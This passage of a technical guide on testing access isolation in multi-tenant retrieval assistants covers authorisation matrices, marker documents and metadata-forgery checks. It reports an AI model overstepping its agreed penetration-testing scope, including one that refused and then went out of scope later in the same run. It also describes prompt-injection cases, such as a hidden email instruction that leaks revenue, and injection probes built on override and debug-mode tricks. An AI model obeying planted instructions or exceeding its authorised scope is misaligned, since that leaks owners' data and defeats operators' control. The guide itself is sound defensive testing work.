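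Papers differ on where the context begins. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which systems that searched first and checked permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 per cent of queries. Arceo and Narsing also filtered after the search but recorded no leaks, probably because they trust everything inside the server process. A tester should agree with the owner beforehand on whether a chunk that the application fetched and then dropped counts as a leak.

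**An answer can reveal that a document exists without revealing its contents.** Ben asks for the file on a merger with Birch, and the assistant tells him he lacks permission to see it. No chunk has reached the prompt, so the formula is satisfied, but non-interference fails because deleting the file would change the reply. Error messages can also reveal what exists. According to Elastic, some of the engine's functions return a "not found" error for a nonexistent index even to users with no right to know whether it exists, which lets them tell real names from invented ones. To test for this, the tester requests a real forbidden document and an invented one, then compares the replies. Whether a difference matters depends on the title. Alder's sales team would learn little from the existence of a supply contract, but might learn something from the existence of a merger file.

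**A permitted summary contains forbidden text.** A nightly job summarises the Alder contract and the price list together and saves the result where all Alder staff can read it. The formula allows Ben to read the summary, but it includes the contract's notice period, which he isn't allowed to see. If Ana had written the summary and chosen to share it, that would be Alder's own decision. Here, a program with a service account shared it without anyone at Alder deciding to.

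*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) offers a principle that would prevent this. Everyone who receives a result must be allowed to read everything that went into it. Only Ana may read both of the summary's sources, so only Ana should get the summary.

Their main example shows that checking access for the formula's single user, *u*, may not be enough. Alice asks an email assistant to draft a reply to Bob, whose message contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and propose a meeting on the matching date. The assistant searches Alice's own mailbox, which she is entitled to read, and suggests 7 May because the revenue was $7 million. Alice reviews the draft, sees nothing odd and sends it, revealing the figure to Bob. In such cases, Bhatt and colleagues require the policy to give "permit" for both Alice and Bob. Otherwise,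 they would leave the chunk out or ask Alice for explicit consent. Under this rule, an assistant writing to outsiders can use very little of its owner's information.

**The model knows the fact from training.** If a model learned the notice period during training, it can tell Ben without retrieving anything. Arceo and Narsing exclude this from their guarantee, and it isn't a failure of retrieval isolation, though it may be just as serious for Alder legally. The trace shows whether the fact was retrieved. A marker document also helps distinguish the two cases, because the model can't have learned a string in training that the tester has only just invented. Asking the same question with retrieval turned off gives weaker evidence. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that added context usually makes a model less likely to reproduce training text, but that models reproduce some passages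 only when other text precedes them.

The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on its own files. Bhatt and colleagues propose giving such a model only to people who may read every document in its training set. A model for Ana and Ben could therefore be trained only on the price list, and a model for all three people, including Chloe, could not be trained on any of the three documents. Microsoft has built a version of this rule into Copilot Tuning, its product for fine-tuning on company data.

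### When several accounts pool their answers

With a strict filter, people who pool their answers learn only what at least one of them could already read. Ben and Chloe can combine the price list and the Birch contract, but they can't get the Alder contract, however many accounts they have. Ana could still tell Ben the notice period herself, and no retrieval control can prevent that.

Pooling matters more when the protection is a limit on how much each account can learn. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) analyses services that add random noise to the relevance scores before choosing the top results, to hide whether a particular document is in the index. Differential privacy, the standard theory for this, measures the protection with a number ε. Roughly, adding or removing one document can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most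 e^ε, so an ε of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7.

A provider might promise ε = 1 to each account. Burnat shows that if *k* accounts in the same tenant work together, the joint figure grows in proportion to √*k*:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{joint}} \approx \sqrt{k}\;\varepsilon_{\text{account}}$$

Each query gets fresh noise, so the attackers can repeat a query many times and average the results. The error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Ten accounts bring ε to about 3.2, which allows a factor of about 24, and fifty bring it to about 7.1.

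In a simulation with ε = 4 per account, Burnat measured how well attackers could tell whether an index contained the target document, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Attackers reached 0.531 with one account and 0.638 with twenty, but they used the noisy retrieval scores, which users don't normally see. When they could see only the top five results from an index of a million passages, they reached 0.539 with twenty accounts, even at the loosest privacy setting. This attack therefore seems to pose little practical danger to a large service at present, although the analysis covers only retrieval and not what the model writes afterwards.

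Burnat puts leakage between tenants at zero as long as access control confines each account to its own tenant's index. Extra accounts therefore add little to a test of the contract assistant unless the owner relies on noise or per-account limits, or a side channel like the keyword scores is open. Wang and colleagues estimated that an attacker with 191 free accounts who already knew a credit card's issuer and last four digits could recover the missing digits from a private GitHub file in under a day.

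### Why a filter should be enough, premise by premise

Arceo and Narsing claim that, given four assumptions, their design allows no cross-tenant leaks for any set of questions. The server identifies who is asking, and each chunk carries a tamper-proof label naming its owner. The index compares the asker's identity with the label and returns only matching chunks. No forbidden chunk enters the prompt, so the model can't leak one even if it reveals everything it receives. The argument also requires a fifth premise, that no other route leads to the data, which their design relies on server-side control to ensure.

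| Premise | Example of a failure | Test that examines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The server maps each login to the right tenant and groups | The server trusts a company name sent by Ben's browser | Identity test: log in as each test user, alter or omit the fields sent, and check which tenant and groups the server assigns |
| Nobody can alter ownership metadata | An uploaded file names Birch as its owner and the pipeline believes it | Ingestion test: submit files with forged labels through each connector and read the stored fields |
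| The index applies the filter faithfully | Keyword search ignores the filter | Retriever test: query the index without the model, as each user and in each kind of search |
| The model may leak whatever it receives | None, since this is already the worst case | No test needed for isolation; extraction attempts show how serious a context leak is |
| Every route to the data passes the check | Document preview reads the store under a service account | Route test: list every path to the store and try the same forbidden read through each |

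Unlike the other premises, the one about the model can be false without undermining the argument, because a model that withholds retrieved text does no harm. The premise is also useful to testers, since it makes most of their work independent of which model the owner is running.

Isolation depends on ownership labels being correct as well as immutable. Arceo and Narsing assume only that the labels are immutable, meaning that nobody can change them after ingestion, but a label that is wrong at ingestion then stays wrong. Immutability also suits a company name much better than a list of permitted groups, which has to change when Ana changes jobs. The tester therefore has to compare the labels with the source as well as try to forge them. Liu and colleagues found that claims of zero leakage almost always rest on fragile assumptions, such as perfectly clean permission metadata. In one study they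 cite, a defence remained vulnerable when the experimenters randomly corrupted 5 to 10 per cent of the labels.

The premise about the index applies only where the index can filter during the search. For stores that can't, Arceo and Narsing's software removes forbidden chunks after the search. The tester should find out whether the index or the software does the filtering, because testing one won't reveal a fault in the other.

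The conclusion doesn't follow if any one premise is false. If Ben asks the chat interface for the Alder contract and gets it, the tester knows only that something failed. The tests in the table help narrow down which premise was false. They also catch faults that the chat request can miss. For example, the index filter may be missing, but Ben still won't get the Alder contract if it ranks sixth and the application takes only five chunks.

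### Arceo and Narsing's two-by-two experiment

Arceo and Narsing tested the design in OGX, an open-source framework for LLM applications formerly called Llama Stack. They varied gating, their name for the permission check at retrieval, and whether the loop of searching and calling the model ran in the client, which is software on the user's side, or on the server. This gave four configurations.

The three tenants and their 300 documents, of about 512 tokens each, were synthetic. The researchers sent each configuration 300 cross-tenant probes, 90 injection probes and 300 questions that the user was allowed to ask. The injections included attempts to override instructions, impersonate a privileged role and exploit a supposed debug mode. The leakage rate is calculated from what the search returned, so it measures leaks into the context.

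| Control | Gating | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked (of 90) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client | Off | 98–100% | 72 |
| Client | On | 0% | 0 |
| Server | Off | 98–100% | 56 |
| Server | On | 0% | 0 |

The two client rows differ only in gating, as do the two server rows, so the gate clearly caused the drop to zero. The ungated rows may be the more valuable half of the table because they show that the probes could reach the forbidden documents. Without that evidence, the zeros would mean very little. A tester with a separate copy of a product can make the same comparison by running the same questions with the filter off and then on.

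In the injection tests, the leaks without the gate came from ordinary search, not from the injected commands. With the gate on, the prompt's text does not affect the policy check, so no wording should cause a leak. The 90 probes confirm that the code follows this design, but they provide little evidence about a system in which the model can set its own filters.

The table also can't show the benefit of server-side control, since both gated rows are zero. Arceo and Narsing argue for it because a hostile client could skip the gated search and call an ungated one, which would bring back the leaks in the first row. The argument is sound, but none of the reported probes came from a client that did this.

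The experiment has other limits because the experimenters tested a synthetic system they had designed themselves. A mock login service matched tokens to tenants, so the experimenters assumed that identity mapping works. They also created the documents and knew who owned each one, so the labels were accurate. No connector had to interpret a folder's inherited permissions, and no user changed department during the experiment. The probes did not test the boundary between Ana and Ben. Zero leaks in 300 attempts is also compatible with a small leakage rate.

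None of this is unusual for the field. Liu and colleagues rated 109 of their 118 studies as raising some concern about independence, because researchers almost always test their own defences against attacks they have written themselves. Only 11 studies let the attacker ask several questions and adapt to the replies, so it is less impressive that 108 of the 118 reported an improvement.

Two flaws recorded in the months before the paper came out in May 2026 show how the premise about other routes can fail. In January, Red Hat (2026), the software company where Arceo and Narsing work, recorded a flaw in Llama Stack that wrote a database password to the server's logs in plain text when the system used a particular vector store. Anyone who could read the logs could potentially use the password to log in to the store directly, bypassing OGX's gate. The second flaw appeared in the US National Vulnerability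 Database (NVD) in March. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-12805* (2026), the software that installed Llama Stack on Red Hat's AI platform set no network restriction around each installation, so a direct network request could reach a service in another partition of the same cluster. Another 300 cross-tenant probes wouldn't have found either flaw, because neither involves a question to the assistant.

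## How the active-testing phase is organised

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* describes the active-testing phase as the period in which testers exploit systems. For the contract-search assistant, this means sending requests as Ana, Ben and Chloe and checking what comes back. Most of the effort goes into setting up a system in which the tester would recognise a leak and running the tests in an order that shows where a leak came from.

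### Accounts, marker documents and a test index

AppSec Labs asks its clients for two accounts in different ownership scopes, with different documents in each. That is the minimum for testing the boundary between Alder and Birch. A companion page, AppSec Labs' *Authorization testing*, calls for one account for every role, a newly registered account if users can sign themselves up, and at least two accounts at the same privilege level in different tenants. The privilege levels need to match because an administrator at Birch might legitimately be able to read Alder's contract, and the tester would then learn nothing about the boundary. If the owner can't supply an account for some role, the tester reports that role as untested.

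Testers also need marker documents to search for from these accounts, with a different marker in each section. The search returns chunks, so if only the first page had a marker, a leak of page 14 would go unnoticed. Separate markers also show which part leaked. The text around each marker should be an ordinary clause about notice periods or prices, because an embedding search will not find a meaningless string in answer to a normal question. Distinctive invented facts also help, such as a notice period of 83 days for Alder and 67 for Birch, because a model that paraphrases the clause may drop the marker but keep the number.

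Jannawar (2026) used this technique on a small retrieval system in a master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*. Jannawar placed ten markers in restricted personnel, financial and executive documents, then sent questions designed to draw them out. Four of the markers appeared in the model's answers, which proves that they leaked. The other six are ambiguous because the search may have fetched them without the model repeating them.

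A retrieval trace removes that ambiguity. A useful trace records the identity the application passed to the search, the filter it applied, the chunks returned with their scores, and the chunks included in the prompt. If no trace is available, AppSec Labs suggests asking questions that the model could answer only if it had seen the forbidden text. This can reveal a leak but can't rule one out.

AppSec Labs also wants an index that is separate from the live product and that the owner can rebuild. Testers will add documents and change permissions, so after a few days nobody can be sure what the index contains. Rebuilding it removes the markers and returns every test to the same starting point.

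The configuration should stay fixed as well. According to NIST, administrators sometimes tighten settings before an announced test and relax them afterwards, or try to repair each flaw as soon as the testers find it. Both habits make the results unreliable. If a developer changes the permission filter on Wednesday, Tuesday's results no longer apply to the current system. The tester can guard against this by recording the configuration version with each result. NIST says an activity log should record at least the date and time, the tester's name, the machines involved, the tool, the command and any comments. For a retrieval test, the log also needs the test identity, the exact question and the version of the index.

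### The authorisation matrix

The authorisation matrix states the correct result of every test before anyone runs it. OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* builds such a table from features and roles, and treats data as an optional third dimension. Retrieval makes the third dimension essential, because Ana and Ben may both use the search feature and differ only in the documents it may show them. For the running example, the matrix looks like this:

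| | Alder contract | Alder price list | Birch contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Ben | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Chloe | Deny | Deny | Allow |

Each cell covers several routes to the same document, and a developer may have protected one and forgotten another. Suppose the assistant has four: search, fetching a document by its identifier, answers that the application has cached (stored for reuse), and previews of the sources behind an answer. For one document and two people, the tests are:

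| Route | Ana and the Alder contract | Ben and the Alder contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Ana asks about the notice period, and the trace contains the clause | Ben asks the same question, and the trace does not contain it |
| Fetch by identifier | Ana requests the contract by its number and receives it | Ben sends the same number and gets nothing |
| Cached answer | Ana repeats her question and gets the right answer again | Ben asks Ana's question just after her and does not get her answer |
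| Source preview | Ana opens the excerpt behind a citation | Ben opens the same link and gets nothing |

The matrix has nine cells with four reads each, for a total of 36 tests. The four permitted cells give 16 positive controls, which are reads that must succeed, and the five forbidden cells give 20 negative tests, which are reads that must fail.

Each document has at least one permitted reader, so each negative test has a positive control for the same document and route. Ben's test of the cache is valid only if the application has already stored Ana's answer.

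The sample program in OWASP's cheat sheet checks whether the application wrongly admits or wrongly refuses a role. It judges both by the web server's response code, where 200 means success and 403 means forbidden. That works for fetching a document by number but not for search. When Ben asks about notice periods, the correct response is a successful search that returns nothing from the contract. The tester has to look for markers in the returned chunks instead.

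The matrix grows quickly. A newly registered account with no groups adds three forbidden cells, and therefore 12 negative tests. A fifth route, such as an export button, adds nine tests to the original 36. OWASP recommends keeping the matrix in a file that both people and programs can read, and running its tests against every release. Its reason is that most authorisation problems arise when developers add or change a feature without working out how that affects permissions.

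### Five layers of a retrieval system

The matrix shows whether a read succeeds, but not which part of the software let it through. For that, OWASP's AI Exchange divides a retrieval system into five layers. Each one raises a different question:

| Layer | Question | Example of a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ingestion | Does the pipeline read files safely and from the right sources? | A crafted PDF makes the parser contact an internal server |
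| Indexing | Do the stored chunks still match their sources, and who can change them? | Alder deletes a contract, but its chunks remain |
| Retrieval | Does a search return only what this user may read? | Keyword search skips the permission filter |
| Prompt assembly | Does the prompt separate retrieved text from the developer's instructions? | A sentence in a supplier's file looks like one of the developer's rules |
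| Output | Can the answer disclose data, or do harm in the program that displays it? | The answer includes an image link that sends text to an outside server |

Retrieval isolation depends mostly on ingestion, indexing and retrieval. Testers cover these layers by testing connectors, metadata and query-time filters. Prompt assembly and output come too late to keep a forbidden chunk out of the context, but they affect how much damage it does.

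Ingestion is easy to neglect because users never see it. AppSec Labs tests it by submitting a document that refers to a server the tester controls, then checking whether that server receives a request. If it does, an outsider who can get a file into the index can make the company's software contact addresses they choose. AppSec Labs notes that the program that reads the documents often has wider network access than the application.

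The layers don't cover every route in the matrix. OWASP mentions caches under indexing, but a preview that opens the original file might bypass the index. The AI Exchange covers tools in a separate scheme, which divides an agent into the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and communication between agents. It is therefore safer to list the routes from the real application and use the layers to diagnose faults.

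### The order of the tests

The tests work best in four steps:

1. Run the positive controls to confirm that permitted reads succeed.
2. Query the retriever directly under each identity, without the model.
3. Repeat the same reads through the application's own interface.
4. Add adversarial prompts and planted documents.

Testers run the positive controls first because negative results mean little without them. These controls also catch routine problems early, such as an expired password or a connector that hasn't finished copying files.

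The direct queries come next because they take little effort to run and their results are easy to judge. The same query against an unchanged index should return the same chunks, and a script can search those chunks for markers. Some indexes accept only the application's service account, so the tester can't query them as Ben. The tester should then call the narrowest component that does accept Ben's identity, which is usually the code that adds the filter. The tester should also record that anyone who obtains the service account's credentials can read everything in the index.

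Testing through the application's interface covers components that the direct query bypassed, including the login session, the orchestrator, the cache and the source previews. Any of these can fail to keep a request tied to the user who made it. This step also establishes how serious a fault is, because a chunk that leaks only when someone queries the retriever from inside the company's network is a less serious finding than one that Ben can get from the chat box.

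Adversarial prompts come last because they can interfere with the other tests. Their instructions can stay in the conversation history and affect later answers, and planted documents change what the search returns for every user. OWASP recommends a similar sequence for testing planted documents, in which the tester puts the document through the real pipeline, confirms that the search retrieves it, and only then checks whether the model follows its instructions. Otherwise the tester might conclude that the model resisted an instruction it never received.

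Testing the retriever before the chat interface makes sense even when the tester has only two days, because a failed attempt through the chat box is hard to interpret and a script might run the 12 search tests against the retriever in a few minutes. Those tests cover each combination of three users and three documents, with the three forbidden Alder searches repeated as keyword searches. Starting with the interface is reasonable if the owner only wants to know whether an outsider can get in, since a real attacker usually has no other access.

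The results from the four steps, taken together, narrow down the location of a fault. For Ben and the Alder contract, the main patterns are:

| Ana's control | Ben, retriever | Ben, application | Ben, adversarial prompt | Where to look first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | Any result | Any result | Any result | Ingestion or indexing, or the test account; a pass for Ben means nothing yet |
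| Works | Leak | Leak | Not needed | The chunk's stored permissions, or the filter |
| Works | Leak | No leak | No leak | The same places; a later check in the application is hiding the fault |
| Works | No leak | Leak | Not needed | The identity the application passes on, the cache or the preview |
| Works | No leak | No leak | Leak | A filter or tool setting that the model controls |

Suppose a marker from the contract appears in the trace when Ben uses the chat, but not when the tester queries the retriever as Ben. The application may have reworded Ben's question before searching, so the tester copies the exact search text from the trace and sends it to the retriever as Ben. The marker still doesn't appear, so the stored permissions and the filter work for this query. The tester then compares the two requests and finds that the application's request carries the service account's identity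 instead of Ben's, which explains the leak. With only the chat result, the tester would also have had to consider the connector, the metadata, the filter and the cache.

If the retriever itself leaks a chunk, the tester next reads that chunk's permission field. If the field lists only Alder's legal team, the filter is at fault. If it also lists the sales team, the mistake happened earlier, when the connector read the permissions or the pipeline stored them.

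### Prompt injection and the other work of the phase

A full test of the assistant also covers prompt injection, output handling, tool calls and resource use. Isolation tests should normally come first, because they show what an attacker could gain from flaws in these other areas. A successful injection in Ben's session is much less serious if the session can reach only the price list.

Tool calls need the same testing as searches. OWASP recommends bypassing the model and sending crafted calls to the software that authorises them, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions is not enforced. If the assistant can email documents, the tester would call the email tool from Ben's session and try to send the Alder contract. Later, the tester would plant an instruction in a document and check whether it can trigger the same tool.

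For output handling, testers check whether links, formatting or code in an answer can do harm in the user's browser or in another program. Resource tests check for missing limits. Jannawar's test suite sends requests faster and faster until the server replies with code 429 ("too many requests"), and records the rate that triggered it. Resource tests are best left until the end because they slow down everything else, and a search that times out can look like a search that found nothing.

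Prompt injection has the most detailed procedure. The AI Exchange sets out nine steps:

1. Collect known attacks and check that they cover the main techniques. Set aside those whose consequences the owner would accept.
2. Tailor the attacks to the application, its sensitive data and its tools.
3. Pair each attack with a way to detect success, and send it through the same interface and filters that real users' requests pass through.
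4. If the application reads untrusted material, deliver attacks by that route too.
5. Add variations, such as synonyms, encodings and changes of format.
6. Run the tests several times, with the live product's model, prompts, tools and permissions.
7. Examine each technical success to see how much harm it could do.
8. Decide whether the owner can accept that harm, given how likely the attack is and how quickly staff would respond to an alert.
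9. Repeat the test regularly and update the attacks.

The pairing in the third step strongly affects the quality of the results. In one of OWASP's examples, the tester asks for a person's phone number and counts any series of digits as success. This criterion would also flag an invoice number or a phone number that the model made up. With marker documents, the tester can avoid both errors by searching for an exact string. For actions, OWASP advises checking what happened downstream, such as whether a tool sent an email, instead of relying on the model's reply.

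A single message is also a weak test of a chat application. OWASP recommends testing long conversations separately, because a model that refuses a request on the first turn may comply by the tenth. The test set also needs ordinary, harmless requests, because a filter that blocks every attack is of little use if it also blocks half of Ana's legitimate questions.

The eighth step shows how this differs from a test of isolation. An owner may reasonably accept that a determined user can make the assistant write a rude poem. But Alder has already decided, in its authorisation matrix, that Ben may not read the contract, so any leak of it to him is a failure. The number of attempts it took affects only the severity.

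### When to stop

US government bodies publish rules for members of the public who look for flaws in their systems. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, requires these researchers to stop testing once they have established that a vulnerability exists or found any sensitive data. They must then notify the agency immediately and show the data to nobody else. The *Vulnerability disclosure policy* of the registry for US government web addresses has the same rule.

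These policies are for outsiders without a contract, and a commissioned test can't follow them exactly because the first leaked marker would end the work, perhaps with 19 of the 20 negative tests still to run. It makes more sense for the tester to record a leaked invented marker and carry on, but stop if real data appears. CISA's template also limits exploits to what is necessary to confirm a flaw, which works well for commissioned tests too. One chunk with a marker in it proves that Ben can reach the contract, so the tester doesn't need to extract the rest.

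The rules of engagement for the contract assistant could require the tester to stop in any of these cases:

- Real customer or personal data appears in a trace, an answer or a log.
- A request reaches a system or a tenant outside the agreed scope.
- There are signs that a real intruder is or has been in the system.
- The live service slows down or fails.
- A planted document reaches someone who is not part of the test.

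NIST recommends that testing stop until the organisation has dealt with the incident and approved a restart. Often, testing needs to pause only on the systems involved. If a real Birch clause turns up in Ben's search results, all queries to that index should stop, but work on the login page can continue. The plan should name the person who can approve a restart, since otherwise the tester may lose days waiting or, worse, decide alone. The tester should report a severe flaw immediately, even if nothing has gone wrong.

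When real data has appeared in a test, copies may be in the application's logs, the retrieval trace, the model provider's records, the tester's screen recording and any AI tool the tester was using. The activity log helps in finding them because it gives the time and the exact query. The owner should decide what to delete and when, as some of those records may be needed to work out how long the data was exposed.

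Jannawar distinguishes a security failure, which developers have to repair, from a privacy failure, which may also create a legal duty to notify people under laws such as the EU's GDPR. A leaked marker is only a security failure, but a leak of a real employee's salary is both, so the owner's lawyers need to know about it. The tester also has to find out why the test system contained real data. Perhaps somebody copied the live index instead of building a new one, or the system was still connected to the live store. Testing should not resume until the owner has fixed the cause.

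At the end of the engagement, the tester's files become a risk because they list attacks that work. NIST warns that simply deleting files doesn't remove them securely. Some organisations don't let outside testers keep any data after the final report. NIST suggests that a member of such an organisation verify the erasure.

### People, prompt libraries and automated testers

AppSec Labs labels five of its six retrieval tests as manual and the sixth as partly automated, because the tests involve two identities and sometimes a full indexing cycle between planting a document and asking about it. Designing the tests does require a person, who has to find out who should be able to read what and write questions whose answers exist only in the forbidden documents. Once that work is done, a script can run all 36 tests in the matrix after every release, including the preview-link checks that a human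 tester might skip.

Fixed prompt libraries take little effort to run and allow comparisons between versions, but they are only loosely matched to any particular application. Jannawar's library contains 279 prompts, most of them from hacking competitions and research papers. These reportedly succeeded 39.8 per cent of the time against a lightly protected chatbot and 13.6 per cent against one with stronger instructions. Tailoring the prompts seemed to help. Four of ten prompts aimed at the restricted documents in the retrieval system succeeded, as did seven of a second ten refined after the first pass. Jannawar also built a program that repeatedly altered the most promising prompts, and it broke through the defences of all three test systems within five rounds.

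There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The thesis reports only one run of the altering program per system and describes several results as "expected". The outcome counts for the lightly protected chatbot add up to 199, not 279. The comparison between the two sets of ten prompts is plausible, but the sample is small. Even if the figures are right, a general library of injection prompts is a poor test of isolation, because it contains no questions about Alder's notice period.

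General-purpose tools have a similar gap. When OWASP reviewed five open-source tools for testing generative AI in 2024, it marked only Promptfoo as covering indirect prompt injection and none as covering data disclosure. The tools may have improved since. They can still save a tester a lot of work by sending and varying prompts and storing the replies, but the tester has to supply the accounts, documents and markers.

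AI agents, which plan and carry out their own attacks, are more flexible. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, and nine of the eleven flaws it reported were valid. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. However, the agents reported more false positives than the professionals and had trouble with graphical interfaces.

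The testing method also makes a large difference to how many flaws agents find. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, tested agents on five web applications that contained 118 known flaws. General models found 4 to 8 per cent of the flaws when simply told to look for vulnerabilities, and 10 to 19 per cent when given professional security tools. When the researchers gave agents a structured procedure for each type of flaw, detection rose above 50 per cent per type. The exact gap is uncertain because the last figure uses a different measure, the researchers build competing security models, and newer general models have replaced the ones they tested.

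The structured agents kept a separate, named login for each test user, which stopped them from confusing sessions. This is directly useful for isolation tests. An agent that sends Ben's question with Ana's login will report a leak that never happened. It is worse if the agent sends the question from an account with no access at all, because it will then report a pass and may miss a real leak.

### A controlled study of testers with and without an LLM

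Most professional testers now work with a model instead of handing the job over to one. In *Beyond Automation* (November 2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by recruiting 40 people with penetration-testing experience and matching them in 20 pairs, mainly by the amount of that experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use the coding agent Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, and the other could not use any LLM. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a company network, with the same written scope. The network had an outward-facing zone and three internal zones that testers could reach only by breaking through.

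| Measure | With an LLM | Without an LLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid findings per person, mean | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Valid findings per person, median | 14 | 2 |
| Machines or services with a finding, mean | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| People with a finding in the internal zones | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested something out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Out-of-scope attempts, total | 505 | 8 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the LLM had more findings and a higher severity score. But the best individual score, 158, went to someone working without an LLM, and the unassisted group found 16 flaws that the assisted group missed, 11 of them rated high or critical. The assisted testers tended to follow the same path, probably because they all had the same model. Of the 13 who reached the internal zones, 12 got in through the same application.

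The extra findings also took more checking. Reviewers rejected 25.5 per cent of the assisted group's 411 candidate findings and about 19 per cent of the other group's 139. In one report, an assisted tester attributed stolen credentials to the wrong machine. A tester could similarly attribute a marker to the wrong user in a retrieval test, so a report should link each claimed leak to its trace.

The overreach is the most worrying result. Four people made 87 per cent of the 505 attempts, but 11 of the other 16 assisted testers also left the scope at least once. The written limits were clear. In one case the model offered an out-of-scope network as a possible next step and treated the tester's selection of it as permission. It continued even after it had identified the network as outside the original scope. In another case the model refused to test outside the scope, then did so later in the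 same run.

Yu and colleagues also ran the model alone. It produced 22 valid findings, more than the average assisted tester, but none in the internal zones. It also made 73 out-of-scope attempts, whereas Lin and colleagues reported that none of their agents left the scope. In Lin and colleagues' study, a researcher watched every agent, ready to end the session, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. The studies used different models and networks, so the supervision may not explain the difference.

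The study was limited to one network, one model and eight hours. The target was a conventional network, not an LLM application, so the gain in findings may not apply to retrieval tests, where much of the work is in preparing the matrix and the documents. The lesson about scope probably does apply. Yu and colleagues conclude that technical controls should enforce the scope, for example by checking each of the model's actions against a list of permitted targets or by restricting its network access.

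In the contract assistant example, an agent could overreach by logging in as Ben, finding a route to Birch's real contracts and continuing to read. Telling the agent not to do this is weak protection. The owner can instead give it credentials that work only for the test tenants, send its traffic through a proxy that blocks every address outside the test, and point it at an index that contains only invented documents.

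## Testing metadata handling

A correct filter will still return a forbidden chunk to Ben if the pipeline stored the wrong permissions with it, or if Ben supplied the permissions himself.

### Access, trust and descriptive fields

Only some of the fields stored with a chunk affect who can read it:

| Kind | Fields on a chunk of the Alder contract | What the software does with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
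| Access | Company, permitted groups, classification | Decides whether a user's search may return the chunk |
| Trust and ranking | Author, date, source | Moves the chunk up or down the results, or gives the model a reason to believe it |
| Descriptive | Title, page number, keywords, captions | Helps the search find the chunk and the user recognise it |

Only the access fields are a security control, because only they can exclude a chunk regardless of the question. If the search ranks old documents lower and the Alder contract dates from 2019, a vague question from Ben about suppliers may no longer retrieve it, but a question worded like the notice clause probably will.

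A metadata field's name doesn't show whether it controls access or only describes the document. A classification of "confidential" controls access if the filter reads it, but is only descriptive if the application prints it as a banner. To find out, the tester changes the value on a test document to one that should exclude the user, then repeats the search. If the search still returns the chunk, the field isn't controlling access.

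Filtering on metadata works only while the permission data stays available during retrieval, as *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) points out, so the access fields have to survive every step from upload to search. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this kind of filtering as adequate for regulated data only with some assurance that the metadata is intact. One check at each stage can provide that assurance:

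| Stage | Set-up | Expected result | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upload | Ben uploads a file and chooses no permissions | The server takes "Alder" from his login and applies the owner's documented default group | The value comes from the file, the browser or a model's guess |
| Overwriting | Ben uploads a file that declares "Birch" | The server rejects the file or stores "Alder" | The index stores "Birch" |
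| Inheritance | The tester splits, re-indexes and converts the Alder contract | Every chunk lists Alder and Alder legal | Any chunk has another value or none |
| Bad values | The tester stores chunks with missing, empty and malformed groups | No ordinary user can retrieve them, and staff get an alert | A user retrieves one, or nobody notices |
| Label edits | An administrator restricts the price list to Alder legal | Every stored chunk changes within the agreed time | Some chunks still list all staff |
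| Disclosure | Ben asks about the Alder contract | No title, path or owner appears in the response | A citation, link or error names the contract |

### Ben uploads a file for Birch

The tester should run the upload check on every route that files can take into the system, such as the upload form, the API and any bulk import. The form may assign Ben's file to Alder sales while an old import script assigns everything to all staff. If so, the script should call the same code as the form to assign files.

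For the overwriting check, the tester works through four steps:

1. Prepare a page about delivery terms, with a marker and an invented delivery time of 41 days.
2. Upload it as Ben, intercept the request and change the company from "Alder" to "Birch".
3. Read the stored fields.
4. Log in as Chloe, ask how long delivery takes and look for the marker in the retrieval trace.

If the marker appears in Chloe's trace, Ben can put text of his choice in front of another company's staff. He can't read Birch's data this way, because a false label on his own file only exposes that file. The finding concerns the reliability of Chloe's answers, and it is more serious if the planted text contains instructions for the model.

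To find a disclosure, the tester has to change the label on a document that Ben can't read. For example, Ben uploads a new file under the Alder contract's document number and lists its group as "Alder sales". A poorly designed pipeline might treat the file as a new version and apply its group to all the chunks already stored under that number. Ben's next search would then return the real notice clause.

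A declared group is harder to judge than a declared company. If Ben marks his own file for Alder's legal team, he may simply be sharing it with them, so the tester needs to know the owner's rule on sharing. *Everything Is a VisionBlock* (2026), on a system for creating shared content, treats adding a version and changing the ACL as separate rights. Under that arrangement, Ben could have the right to edit a document but not to decide who reads it.

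The same field may also have several sources. The tester can put "Birch" in the PDF's internal properties and "Alder legal" in the upload form, then see which value reaches the index.

AppSec Labs includes this check in its test of similarity manipulation, where the tester tries to set metadata that widens a document's reach. The catalogue maps the test to CWE-807, the entry in a public list of software weaknesses for security decisions that rely on untrusted input. To fix the weakness, the server should take the company from the verified login and ignore any other value. If users may choose groups, the server should accept only groups that the user may share with, and it should check that the user may change permissions before it replaces an existing document.

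The same condition applies to the permission check in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026). The check compares each item's tenant and sensitivity labels with the user's, and it resists forged labels only if the system assigns them and the uploader can't. In Thornton's experiments, attacks that forged up to 10 per cent of the metadata obtained nothing, but the check still depends on that condition.

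### One chunk of the contract loses its group field

Suppose the Alder contract has 16 chunks. Someone corrects a badly scanned page, and the job that re-indexes it writes the new text of the notice clause without its permitted groups. The other 15 chunks are fine. What happens next depends on how the system interprets a missing value:

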